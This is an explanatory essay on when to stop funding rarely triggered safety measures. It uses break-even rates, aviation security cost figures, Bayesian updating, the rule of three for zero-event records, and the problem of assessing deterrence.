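# When to stop paying for safety measures that are rarely triggered

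## What is being decided, and what does it depend on?

A safety measure is anything that someone pays for continuously or repeatedly to prevent, detect or limit a harmful event. Examples include standby pumps, night guards, armed officers on aircraft and monitoring of computer systems. Many of these measures guard against events so rare that people pay for years without one occurring, and eventually someone asks whether to stop paying. This is a question in decision analysis, but engineers, weather forecasters and regulators have each worked on their own versions of it.

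Take an industrial site that pays 1 million dollars a year for a safeguard and in ten years has never needed it. The finance director points to 10 million dollars spent with nothing to show for it. The safety manager answers that one bad day would cost 50 million. Both are right, and to get any further they need some definitions:

- A trigger is an occasion that calls for the measure, whether or not the measure then works. Reliability engineers call it a demand.
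- Exposure is the period during which a trigger could have occurred. The site counts it in years; others count miles, trials or queries.
- The trigger rate is the expected number of triggers per unit of exposure.
- The loss is what a trigger costs if nothing stops it, here 50 million dollars.
- Effectiveness is the share of that loss that the measure averts. The site's engineers put it at 0.8, so a trigger would still cost 10 million dollars on average with the safeguard in place.

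### The one-period test

Consider a single year. Without the safeguard, the site's expected loss is the trigger rate times 50 million dollars. With it, the site pays 1 million for certain and still expects to lose the trigger rate times 10 million. Subtract one from the other, and the safeguard is worth its price as long as

trigger rate × effectiveness × loss > annual cost.

Each trigger costs the site 0.8 × 50 = 40 million dollars less if the safeguard is there. At 1 million dollars a year, the two sides balance when triggers come once in 40 years, or at a rate of 0.025 a year. That is the break-even rate: annual cost divided by the product of effectiveness and loss. If the true rate is higher, the site should keep paying, and if it is lower the money would do more good elsewhere. (Over many years, restart costs and the chance to learn more complicate the rule.)

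Meteorologists know a simpler form of this decision as the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. Someone can pay a fixed cost to protect against ice or heavy rain, or do nothing and risk a larger loss. In the example Palmer and Richardson work through in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. The precaution there averts the whole loss, so the calculation doesn't need a term for effectiveness. The larger difference is that a weather user gets a new probability with every forecast and can check a season of them against what happened, while the site has no forecast and no events to check one against.

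This is why it helps to solve for the rate instead of assuming one. In *Security ROI*, Schneier (2008) describes a company that fears a 20-million-dollar embarrassment with odds of 1 in 10,000 a year, which justifies spending 2,000 dollars a year to prevent it. If a vendor presents a web analysis that puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, the same calculation justifies 20,000 dollars. Neither estimate of the odds has much evidence behind it, and Schneier thinks the problem gets worse for rarer and costlier events.

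Break-even analysis still requires a guess, but leaves it to the end, where the person responsible can examine it. The White House budget office tells US agencies to ask how small a rule's unquantified benefits could be before its net benefit fell to zero, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). The Department of Homeland Security did something similar for a proposed programme to control ammonium nitrate, calculating how often a bombing like the one in Oklahoma City would have to happen to offset the programme's cost. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) recommends that agencies first look for upper or lower bounds on the unknown quantity, or for comparable cases where someone has already put a value on it. If they find neither, they should name the missing information and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify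 the costs. For the site, the statement would be that the safeguard is worth having if it is triggered more often than once in 40 years.

### Three measures with the same record

Aviation security shows how much work the other factors do. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller applied the test to three US measures against a repeat of the hijackings of September 11, 2001. One is a secondary barrier, a light gate that blocks the aisle while the cockpit door is open in flight. The others are pilots trained to carry guns and air marshals who travel among the passengers. For a loss of 50 billion dollars per attack, Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, arrived at these figures:

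| Measure | Yearly cost | Added reduction in risk | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barrier | $13.5 million | 5% | one attack in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | one attack in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 attacks a year |

Nobody has breached a US flight deck since 2001, so all three measures have the same history. Yet the break-even rates of the barrier and the marshals differ by a factor of more than 400. Even if both the loss and the marshals' effectiveness were doubled, there would have to be more than one attack every two years to justify the marshals. Stewart and Mueller describe their inputs as uncertain and subjective, but a gap this wide would remain even if those inputs were off by a lot.

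The 5 percent for the barrier is a share of all hijacking attempts, so it should be used with the rate of all attempts. Stewart and Mueller assume that the barrier alone would stop 75 percent of the hijackers who reached it. But they also estimate that the other layers of security already foil 93 percent of attempts, so adding the barrier raises the total only to about 98 percent. An analyst who counted as triggers only the attempts that got past every other layer would use 75 percent and a much lower rate, and should reach the same answer. Using 75 percent with the rate of all attempts, or 5 percent with the lower rate, would put the result out by a factor of about 15.

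Cost and rate also have to cover the same period. In June 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a final rule requiring secondary barriers on new passenger aircraft. It divided the rule's cost, 236.5 million dollars, by the 35.7 billion that it expected one attack to cost, and reported a break-even probability of 0.66 percent a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Secondary Cockpit Barriers for Airline Aircraft* (2023) repeats the figure as roughly one attempt every 150 years. But the 236.5 million is the present value of costs from 2023 to 2072. A member of the public objected that the FAA should have used the annualised cost, 20.3 million dollars, which gives 0.057 percent a year, or one attack in about 1,760 years. The FAA rejected the objection, but the commenter was right. The same mistake for the site would be to divide ten years of payments by 40 million dollars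 and read the result, 0.25, as a yearly rate.

The FAA's calculation also assumes that the barrier always works. Replacing that 100 percent effectiveness with Stewart and Mueller's 5 percent, and using the yearly cost in the numerator, gives a break-even rate of about 1.1 percent a year, or one attempt in 88 years. The two corrections have opposite effects and happen to offset each other, leaving the result within a factor of two of the FAA's. Congress had already ordered the rule in 2018, so these calculations did not decide whether to adopt it. Most of the FAA's temporary exemptions for airlines expired on July 31, 2026, according to Infobae's *La segunda barrera que nació del 11-S* (2026), so airlines are now adding the barrier after a quarter of a century without a breach.

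### Ending protection and ending a test

A "stopping rule" sets what evidence is enough to end spending or testing, and is preferably fixed in advance. People use the term for two quite different decisions.

Suppose the site also spends 50,000 dollars a year on a trial run, in which engineers start the safeguard and see whether it performs. The trial run is an evaluation, which means it produces information about a system. If the site cancels the safeguard, it gives up protection, and the next trigger costs 50 million dollars instead of 10 million. If it cancels only the trial run, the safeguard works as well as it did the day before, but the site loses the chance to find and repair faults. Any harm comes later, through some other decision made without that information.

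An evaluation is therefore worth paying for only while some result could change what somebody does. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a test that fails this standard. A physician orders a test for a foot infection, but the test is so inaccurate that the best course is to give the antibiotic whatever the result. The test is worthless even if the infection is serious. The value of a protective measure, by contrast, depends directly on how serious the event would be. Some measures provide both protection and information. A monitoring system, for example, may block an intrusion and also record it, so the site has to value the two functions separately before it cancels either.

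### Which factor a quiet record bears on

Ten years without a trigger is evidence about only one quantity in the one-period test, the rate. The loss would be 50 million dollars whether the site had waited ten years or a hundred. The record also gives no evidence about effectiveness, because a safeguard that has not been triggered has had no chance to succeed or fail.

Evidence on those factors has to come from other sources. Stewart and Mueller based their loss estimates on the damage from past attacks, using about $10 billion for an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion for one like those on the World Trade Center. Trials can provide evidence of effectiveness without a hijacking. Stewart and Mueller cite one in which trained attackers rushed a cockpit door while crew members blocked the way without a barrier, and the results were not satisfactory.

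So even an impeccable record isn't enough for the site to decide, because the break-even rate can change while the record of ten quiet years stays the same. If a trial run showed that the safeguard would avert only 40 percent of the loss, the break-even rate would double to one trigger in 20 years. If new buildings next door raised the loss to 100 million dollars, it would fall to one in 80 years.

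### Not needed, or not worth buying

The finance director complained that the site had nothing to show for its money. The usual reply is to compare such spending to fire insurance. Suppose a house is worth 400,000 dollars, the chance of its burning down in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and the owner pays 600 dollars a year for cover. Over 30 years, 97 percent of such owners will never make a claim. Their insurance is still worth buying, because the price is reasonable given what they know at the time and a fire would ruin them.

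The analogy has a limit. The owner's expected loss is only 400 dollars a year, so the policy fails the one-period test, but it is still sensible. Stewart and Mueller note that some losses, such as bankruptcy, are more than an individual can bear, whereas governments and large corporations can absorb them and normally go by expected values. The site's break-even rate of one in 40 years assumes that its owner can do the same. A smaller firm that would be bankrupted by a 50-million-dollar loss could reasonably keep paying even if the rate were lower.

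People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey told 20 students about a physician who went ahead with a bypass operation that would ease a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 percent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died, though the physician had known the same things in both cases. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Neither study looked at unused safeguards, but budget committees probably have the same bias.

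The only legitimate use of the outcome is to inform the next decision. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Each draw is informative to someone who does not know how many of the cards are red, but not to someone who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back. The site is like the first person, because it does not know the true rate. Ten quiet years can change its estimate of that rate, and so affect whether it should pay for an eleventh, but they cannot show that buying the safeguard was a mistake.

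### Bayes' rule

The engineers can calculate how far to change their belief once they have stated what they believed at the start. Suppose they think the site is either dangerous, with a 1 in 10 chance of a trigger each year, or safe, with a 1 in 100 chance. Before any experience, they consider the two equally likely. That starting belief is the prior.

Of 1,000 such sites, 500 would be dangerous and 500 safe. The probability that a dangerous site goes ten years without a trigger is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so about 174 of the 500 would have a clean record. For a safe site the probability is 0.90, so about 452 would. Of the 626 sites with clean records, 174, or 28 percent, would be dangerous. The engineers' site is one of the 626, so the probability they assign to its being dangerous should fall from 50 percent to 28 percent, which is called the posterior.

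Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. It multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each. For a quiet year that ratio is 0.90 to 0.99, so each quiet year divides the odds of danger by 1.1.

The posterior then goes into the one-period test. At the start, the average of the two rates is 5.5 percent a year, and the safeguard is worth 2.2 million dollars a year in averted loss. After ten quiet years, the weighted average is 3.5 percent and the safeguard is worth 1.4 million. That is still more than it costs, so the site should keep paying. The value drops below 1 million dollars only after the seventeenth quiet year.

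The figure of seventeen years depends heavily on the prior. If the engineers had started at nine to one in favour of danger, it would have taken 40 quiet years to reach the same point. If they had started at nine to one in favour of safety, the safeguard would have been worth only 760,000 dollars a year at the start, and the site should never have bought it. Ten years of experience shifts the odds by a factor of only 2.6 when the event is this rare, so two engineers who started with very different odds will still disagree widely. Those who distrust priors can calculate an upper bound instead, which is the highest rate still compatible with the record, but that bound will not be very low after ten quiet years either.

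## How much does a record of zero events say about the rate?

An upper bound on the rate requires only the probability of a clean record, not a prior. Suppose a hospital performs a new operation on 300 patients without a serious complication. If every patient independently runs the same risk p, each avoids a complication with probability 1 − p, and all n patients do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A series of 300 safe operations would occur about twice in 10 million attempts if the risk were 5 percent, and about three times in four if it were 0.1 percent. The usual upper bound is the risk between these two at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5 percent.

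### The rule of three

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 patients with no events, the upper bound on the rate is 0.994 percent. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, finds that a bound of 1 percent requires 299 trials without an event.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works well once n is above 30. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons at a time when reports of keyhole surgery included claims of zero deaths and even zero complications. Some analysts get 3.7/n from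 the same record because they use the standard two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5 percent for a lower limit. Breitung and Maes (2015) point out in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* that the lower limit is zero when nothing has happened, so the two-sided interval is longer than it needs to be.

For the industrial site, the record is measured in years rather than patients. If triggers occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none in t years is e^(−λt). Setting that to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of 3/t. After ten quiet years the bound is 0.3 a year, or one trigger every three years and four months. That is twelve times the site's break-even rate of one in 40 years, and it would take 120 quiet years to bring the bound down to that rate. For the secondary cockpit barrier, which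 breaks even at one attack in 200 years, it would take 600. Without a prior, a clean record can show that a safeguard is not worth its price only if the safeguard needs frequent triggers to pay for itself.

### What the bound does not say

In a 95 percent bound of 1 percent, the 95 percent is how often the method gives a correct bound across all the records it might be applied to, including those with complications. It is not the probability that the risk is below 1 percent. Suppose the true risk of the operation is 2 percent. Only about one in 430 series of 300 patients will then be free of complications, but the 1 percent bound will be wrong for every one of them. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object for this reason to formulas that analysts use only when nothing has happened. The answer is then known before the data arrive, and it's unclear what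 the confidence level refers to.

A probability statement about the risk itself requires a prior. If the prior treats every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the posterior puts 95 percent of its probability below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same as 3/n. But that prior implies a 50 percent chance, before the first patient, that the operation harms more than half the people who have it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider such a belief unreasonable in most cases of this kind.

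The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Risks of 0.99 percent and one in a million both lie below it, but a clean record is much more likely if the risk is one in a million.

### Estimates other than zero

The usual estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, so a record with no events gives an estimate of zero. Breitung and Maes describe a Canadian broadcast in 2013 in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed. In the one-period test, a rate of zero makes every safeguard worthless, however large the loss, even after only one year without an event. The estimate is also unstable. Quigley, Bedford and Walls, in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, consider an event that happens once in 20 years on average. There is a 60 percent chance that it doesn't happen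 in the first ten years, in which case the estimate is zero. If it then happens in the eleventh year, the estimate jumps to 0.09 a year, nearly twice the true rate.

A Bayesian estimate avoids this by averaging over all the rates that remain possible. Laplace's rule of succession starts from the flat prior just described and estimates the probability of an event on the next trial as 1/(n + 2), as if there had been two extra trials, one of them with an event. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event, so the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1).

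Quigley and Revie estimate a non-zero event rate from a record of zero events without using a prior. They first estimate the probability that repeating the same trials would produce no more events than the first run, choosing the estimate that minimizes the largest possible expected error. When n trials have produced no events and n is large, that probability is about two thirds. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 2/3, where p is the probability of an event in each trial, gives an estimate for p of roughly 1/(2.5n).

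Winkler and colleagues give an example where the choice matters. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients, or 0.15 percent. A new agent has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. The table adds the Jeffreys, Laplace and Quigley–Revie estimates for the same patients, and shows how probable it would be to see no reactions if each estimate were true.

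| Method | Estimated risk | Chance of 167 patients without a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 100% |
| Prior based on the old agent | 0.02% | 96% |
| Quigley and Revie | 0.24% | 67% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.30% | 61% |
| Laplace's rule | 0.59% | 37% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 1.8% | 5% |

Someone who compared these figures with 0.15 percent would switch to the new agent based on the first two and stay with the old one based on the other four. The patient data can hardly settle the choice, because an agent exactly as risky as the old one would have a 78 percent chance of producing the same record.

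A single estimate of the rate can hide how uncertain it is. In Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a hospital changes its sepsis treatment and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The national rate is 1 in 100. The 1/(2.5n) formula puts the hospital's new risk at 0.8 percent, which they read as a sign of improvement. But if the risk had stayed at the national rate, the hospital would still have had a 60 percent chance of seeing no deaths. With this formula, any clean record of more than 40 patients would look like an improvement.

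The right number for the one-period test is the posterior mean, the kind of weighted average the site's engineers used, because expected loss is proportional to the rate. Using an upper bound instead can make a danger look less likely. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate puts the chance that she had it below 2 percent, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness. A false-positive rate of zero would make it certain that she had it. The posterior mean, from a prior based on what medical experts knew of the test, gives 5.3 percent. Quigley, Revie and Dawson also warn that the overstatement in bounds compounds when they are multiplied.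 If an accident requires two independent parts to fail and each has passed 300 trials, multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000, while multiplying the two Laplace estimates gives about 1 in 91,000.

### When the prior dominates

For a rate per year, the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The shape a and the exposure b can be read as a imaginary events in b imaginary years, so the mean rate at the start is a/b. The prior density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Multiplying it by e^(−λt), the probability of t quiet years, changes only the b, which becomes b + t. The posterior mean is therefore

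a / (b + t).

Suppose three engineers at the site all start with a mean of 5 percent a year but choose different shapes.

| Shape a | Exposure b (years) | Mean after 10 quiet years | Quiet years until the mean falls to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.3% | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 4.0% | 40 |

It takes b quiet years to halve the starting mean, so the prior dominates as long as the record is shorter than b. After that the influence of b fades, but the influence of a does not. Over a very long quiet period the mean approaches a/t, and the third engineer's estimate is still four times the first's. Only an event can bring them closer, because one trigger adds 1 to each engineer's a and cuts the ratio from four to two. Laplace's rule corresponds to a = 1 and the Jeffreys prior to a = 0.5, which is why they give such different answers for a clean record even though the choice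 between them makes little difference elsewhere.

It is also a reason to look closely at the prior that made the new contrast agent seem so safe. Winkler and colleagues based it on two judgments, a mean risk of 0.15 percent and a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.75 percent. The curve that fits both has a shape parameter of only 0.042 and puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. Few radiologists would have agreed to that if asked. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.02 percent with this prior, but 0.12 percent with a prior that has the same mean and a shape parameter of 1. Winkler and colleagues are right that analysts should use what they know, but fitting a curve to two summary figures can add assumptions that go far beyond that knowledge.

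### Years or decades

Laplace's rule uses the number of trials, so applying it to a site that runs continuously requires deciding whether a trial is a day, a year or a decade, and the choice changes the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as a single trial, which gives a probability of 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade and 2/3 for another quiet one. Byron counts ten yearly trials and multiplies the probabilities of ten more quiet years, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, to get 11/21, or about 52 percent. Using shorter trials brings the probability of another quiet decade down towards one half.

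The two haven't noticed that their priors differ. A flat prior on the chance of an event in a decade gives even odds of a quiet decade before any observation. A flat prior on the chance of an event in a year gives 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1 in 11.

Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to take the limit of ever finer slices. After T quiet years, the probability of no event in the next t years is then

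1 / (1 + t/T),

whatever the unit of time. For the site, the chance of a quiet eleventh year is 10/11. In gamma terms this is a shape of 1 and an exposure of 0, so the estimated rate is 1/T.

They would have preferred a prior that favours no time scale, with a and b both zero. With no events, however, that prior gives a probability of 1 that nothing will ever happen, so they add one imaginary event. They acknowledge that this makes low rates unlikely by assumption, and that the rule performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Under this rule, the owner in the one-period test keeps paying until the quiet period is as long as the break-even interval, which for the site is 40 years. That is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else about the hazard, though owners of safeguards usually have some other information.

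Breitung and Maes reject a related shortcut, which assumes that the next trial will fail and so estimates the rate as 1/(n + 1). For large n this is almost the same as 1/n, the estimate after one real failure, and they consider it wrong to treat the two records alike. They recommend Laplace's 1/(n + 2), which is also close to 1/n. But the same prior gives 2/(n + 2) after one failure, so an analyst who uses it for every record still gets different estimates for zero failures and one failure.

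### Borrowing from similar items

The records of similar items are a more defensible source for a and b. Empirical Bayes methods fit the prior to a pool of such items, then update it for each one. Quigley, Bedford and Walls did this for the British railways' risk model, using 59 types of event that could derail a passenger train. There had been 66 such events in six years, but 54 percent of the types had not occurred at all.

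They assumed that each type has its own constant rate per mile and that these rates vary across the pool according to a gamma distribution. The best fit had a shape of 0.43 and an exposure of 595 million miles. The estimate for any one type is then a weighted average,

w × own rate + (1 − w) × pool average,

where w is the type's own mileage divided by the sum of that mileage and 595 million. For types with 1.54 billion miles of exposure, w is 0.72. A type that never occurred has an own rate of zero, so its estimate is 28 percent of the pool average. That works out at about 0.05 a year, or one derailment in 19 years. From the same six quiet years, Sevilla and Erdil's rule would give 0.17 a year, and the rule of three an upper bound of 0.5. The method also lowers the estimates for types that have occurred often, since some of those probably had bad luck.

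The weakness of this method is that the estimates depend on the choice of pool. Quigley and colleagues split the 59 types into two groups by mileage and fitted each separately. For types with no events, the fitted values imply that the estimates rose by about 80 percent in one group and fell by about 40 percent in the other, although the researchers concluded that the estimates had not changed greatly. A statistical test on the type whose estimate had changed the most could not show which pool it belonged in. They also describe how someone could abuse the method by adding extremely rare hazards that have never occurred, which lowers the average and therefore the estimates for all the other hazards. They suggest having experts assign hazards to pools on grounds other than the event counts. A later paper, *Merging Expert and Empirical Data for Rare Event Frequency Estimation* (Quigley, Hardman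 and colleagues, 2010), adds that the estimates are more accurate when the members of the pool are more alike.

### Many kinds of event, some never seen

In the railway example, a safety manager who applies the rule of three to every type on the list that has never occurred will be too optimistic about at least some of them. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of failing if the type's true rate is just above it, and there are dozens of types.

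Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the largest probability among all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared. If there are M possible kinds and n trials, a bound that holds for all the unseen ones at once is

ln(M/0.05) / n.

With one kind, the bound is the rule of three. With 300 trials, it rises from 1 percent for one kind to 2.5 percent for 100 kinds and 4.1 percent for 10,000. For the 59 derailment types over six years, it is about 1.2 a year, compared with 0.5 for a single type chosen in advance. The bound grows slowly because it depends on M only through its logarithm. The number of kinds still unseen depends on the same data, and Colombi and colleagues warn that using it in place of M would make the bound fail too often.

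If nobody knows how many kinds there are, no bound based on n alone can work, because there could be so many kinds with probabilities just above it that the trials would almost certainly miss one. Colombi and colleagues show that a bound is still possible if it also uses the average number of kinds that turn up per trial, though it shrinks a little more slowly than 1/n. They applied it to tumour samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data, where new mutations kept turning up at a nearly constant pace. In the four cancers they examined in detail, any unseen mutation was present in fewer than 5 percent of patients, and in breast cancer the limit was close to 1 percent.

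This correction is unnecessary when none of the hazards has occurred. If the site's safeguard protects against twenty hazards, including fire and flood, and none has occurred in ten years, the rule of three applies to the whole list. It puts the combined rate below 0.3 a year, and that limit also holds for each hazard, since no single hazard can be more frequent than all twenty together.

### What has to be true

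These formulas assume that the rate is constant, events are independent, future exposure will resemble past exposure, and somebody would have noticed an event. If any of these assumptions fails, the bound can loosen by much more than a different prior would change it.

If the rate has changed, older exposure may not tell us about the present rate. Suppose a new road opened beside the site two years ago and brought heavy traffic. Only those two years are direct evidence, so the bound is 1.5 a year instead of 0.3. Chang simulated risks that fell close to zero for a while and then returned. A rule that declared the risk negligible as soon as the estimate was low enough did so in 99.9 percent of the runs. When the rule also required the estimate to be stable and reasonably certain, it declared the risk negligible in 10.7 percent.

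Trials are not independent when one cause can affect several of them. Suppose the main danger in the hospital's operation is a contaminated batch of anaesthetic, and each batch serves ten patients. If a bad batch harms all ten, the 300 patients count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent.

Exposure can be unrepresentative because it leaves out some people or situations. If the surgeons operated on nobody over 80, and a fifth of future patients will be over 80, the record is consistent with any complication rate in that group, even 100 percent. The upper bound for all future patients is then 0.8 × 1 percent plus 0.2 × 100 percent, or 20.8 percent. Medical knowledge from beyond the 300 operations would lower that bound considerably.

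The choice of starting date can have a similar effect. The rule of three assumes that the length of the record was fixed without regard to the events, but an analyst who starts counting just after the last failure has chosen a quiet stretch. In 1,000 trials, each with a 1 percent risk of an event, the chance that the first 299 are all event-free is 5 percent, but the chance of finding 299 event-free trials in a row somewhere in the record is 37 percent.

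## Could the zero have another cause than safety?

Even a long and representative record doesn't show why nothing happened. Suppose the site also employs night guards, who have logged no break-ins in ten years. Perhaps nobody wants to break in, or burglars exist but haven't come yet. The guards may also have deterred them, or burglars may have come and gone unnoticed. The table gives an example of each explanation, with the chance of a clean log if that example were true.

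| Explanation | Example | Chance of ten years without a logged break-in |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | Nobody wants to break in | 100% |
| Not yet struck | Burglars come once in 20 years, guards or no guards | 61% |
| Deterrence | Burglars would come every two years, but the guards put off 95% of them | 78% |
| Unnoticed | Burglars come every two years, and the guards notice one in ten | 61% |

Someone who found the four examples equally likely at the start should now assign them 33, 20, 26 and 20 percent. Each probability has changed by less than nine points, but the examples call for very different decisions. If nobody wants to break in, the guards are a waste of money. If the guards deter burglars, dismissing them would lead to a break-in every two years. If burglars come unnoticed, the site needs better cameras. The log is strong evidence against burglars who come every two years, ignore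 the guards and are always noticed, because the probability of a decade with nothing in the log would be only 0.7 percent.

The rule of three can allow for deterrence and missed events if someone can estimate them:

upper bound on the rate without the measure = 3 / (years × share not deterred × share noticed).

With no deterrence and perfect detection, the bound after ten years is 0.3 a year, as before. If the guards deter 95 percent of burglars, the bound rises to 6 a year. The log alone isn't enough to estimate the share of burglars deterred or the share of attempts detected.

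### Airbags and guards

Airbags barely change how often cars crash, so a driver who has never needed one has learned something about the crash rate. Guards, however, may deter a burglar who sees them and walks on, and the guards' log won't show it. The log therefore gives the rate of break-ins with guards on duty, but the one-period test requires the rate without them.

Safety engineers distinguish preventive functions, which lower the probability of an accident, from mitigation functions, which only make its consequences less severe (Jahanian, 2025, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*). In a road tunnel, smoke extraction is mitigation, and the operator can count fires whether or not the fans work. Some preventive measures hide their triggers, but a relief valve on a pressure vessel prevents an explosion and the operator can still record each time it opens. How to interpret a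 record of zero therefore depends on whether a trigger leaves a trace when the measure works.

### The preparedness paradox

In the preparedness paradox, precautions prevent the harm that would have justified them, and people conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and some people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. The quiet New Year is poor evidence either way, because little would have gone wrong whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Failures in unrepaired systems would have been more informative.

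It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a strategy for a clean record that came from luck. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) compares a civilisation that watches for asteroids and deflects them with one that spends nothing. The neglectful one will probably see no impact either, and will think its strategy worked. If impacts came once in 10,000 years on average, 99 percent of such civilisations would have a clean record after a century. The prepared civilisation has better evidence for its strategy, because it can count the asteroids it deflected.

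### Testing a claim of deterrence

Under Bayes' rule, a quiet year and a break-in cannot both be evidence that the guards deter intruders. If supporters of the guards take a quiet year as proof that the guards work and a break-in as proof that the site needs more of them, no evidence can count against their claim. The probability of deterrence before the outcome is known has to equal the average of its probabilities after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so if one outcome raises it, the other must lower it. In the example above, ten quiet years raise the probability of deterrence from 25 to 26 percent, and at least one logged break-in in those years would have lowered it to 22 percent.

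Military analysts have the same difficulty. *Dancing in the Dark* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2023) compares it to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog did not bark. The dog might have seen no intruder, but it might also have been asleep or chewing a bone. The paper applies this to Taiwan, which China had not invaded while American promises to defend it grew more open. Those promises may have deterred China. But experts disagreed about whether China wanted to invade at the time, some thought it was not yet in a position to, and its leaders may have been too busy with problems at home.

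Sweijs and Bertolini recommend that analysts first specify the behaviour the threat was meant to prevent. They should then show that the opponent had a motive, the means and an opportunity, and give plausible reasons to think it would have attacked if nobody had tried to deter it. Since nobody can rerun history, they should also compare the case with others where the conditions for deterrence were better or worse, and trace how the opponent reached its decision. Each of these checks could count against a claim of deterrence. For example, if the site's guards deter burglars, similar unguarded buildings nearby should have break-ins.

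An experiment would be stronger evidence. If the claim in the table is right, a site without guards would have a break-in every two years on average. Six similar sites left visibly unguarded for a year would then have three break-ins on average, and the chance of none would be 5 percent. A year without break-ins would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. If burglars would come only once in 20 years, the same test would take 60 site-years, and nobody would run it for an attack that could kill people. Deterrence is hardest to check for the measures with the most at stake, so their owners have to rely on comparisons.

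### Searching and finding nothing

Ecologists often have to decide whether they have missed something. After a campaign to rid an island of rats, managers search for survivors, and a popular rule of thumb is to declare success after two years without a detection. For weeds the wait is often three to five years. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, object that such waiting periods are arbitrary. They recommend calculating the probability of absence from two quantities. The prior is the probability, before the search, that no rats remain. Detection sensitivity is the probability that the search would have found rats if there were any. If nobody finds any, and searchers never mistake another animal for a rat, then

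confidence in absence = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × (1 − detection sensitivity)).

Counting islands shows why. Of 1,000 islands with a prior of 0.9, 900 have no rats and 100 still do. A search with a sensitivity of 0.53 finds rats on 53 of the 100 and misses them on 47. The search therefore finds nothing on 947 islands, of which 900, or 95 percent, are free of rats. For the managers to be 99 percent sure, the search must miss rats on no more than nine of the 100 islands, which requires a sensitivity of 0.91.

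Solving the formula for sensitivity gives (target − prior) / (target × (1 − prior)), where the target is the confidence the managers want. They can set the target by weighing the cost of more searching against that of a false declaration.

| Prior | Sensitivity needed for 95% confidence | Sensitivity needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

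The same search can therefore justify different conclusions. Ramsey and colleagues describe two islands that are identical except that poison bait covered all of one and left large gaps on the other. If the priors are 0.9 and 0.5, a clean search with a sensitivity of 0.53 gives 95 percent confidence for the fully baited island and 68 percent for the other.

Managers can be less sure that a whole region is free of a pest than that any single zone is. If they clear ten zones and are 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are free of the pest is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Ramsey and colleagues recommend that someone keep watching the cleared zones, even if only at low cost. Survivors breed, so a population that one search missed becomes easier to find later.

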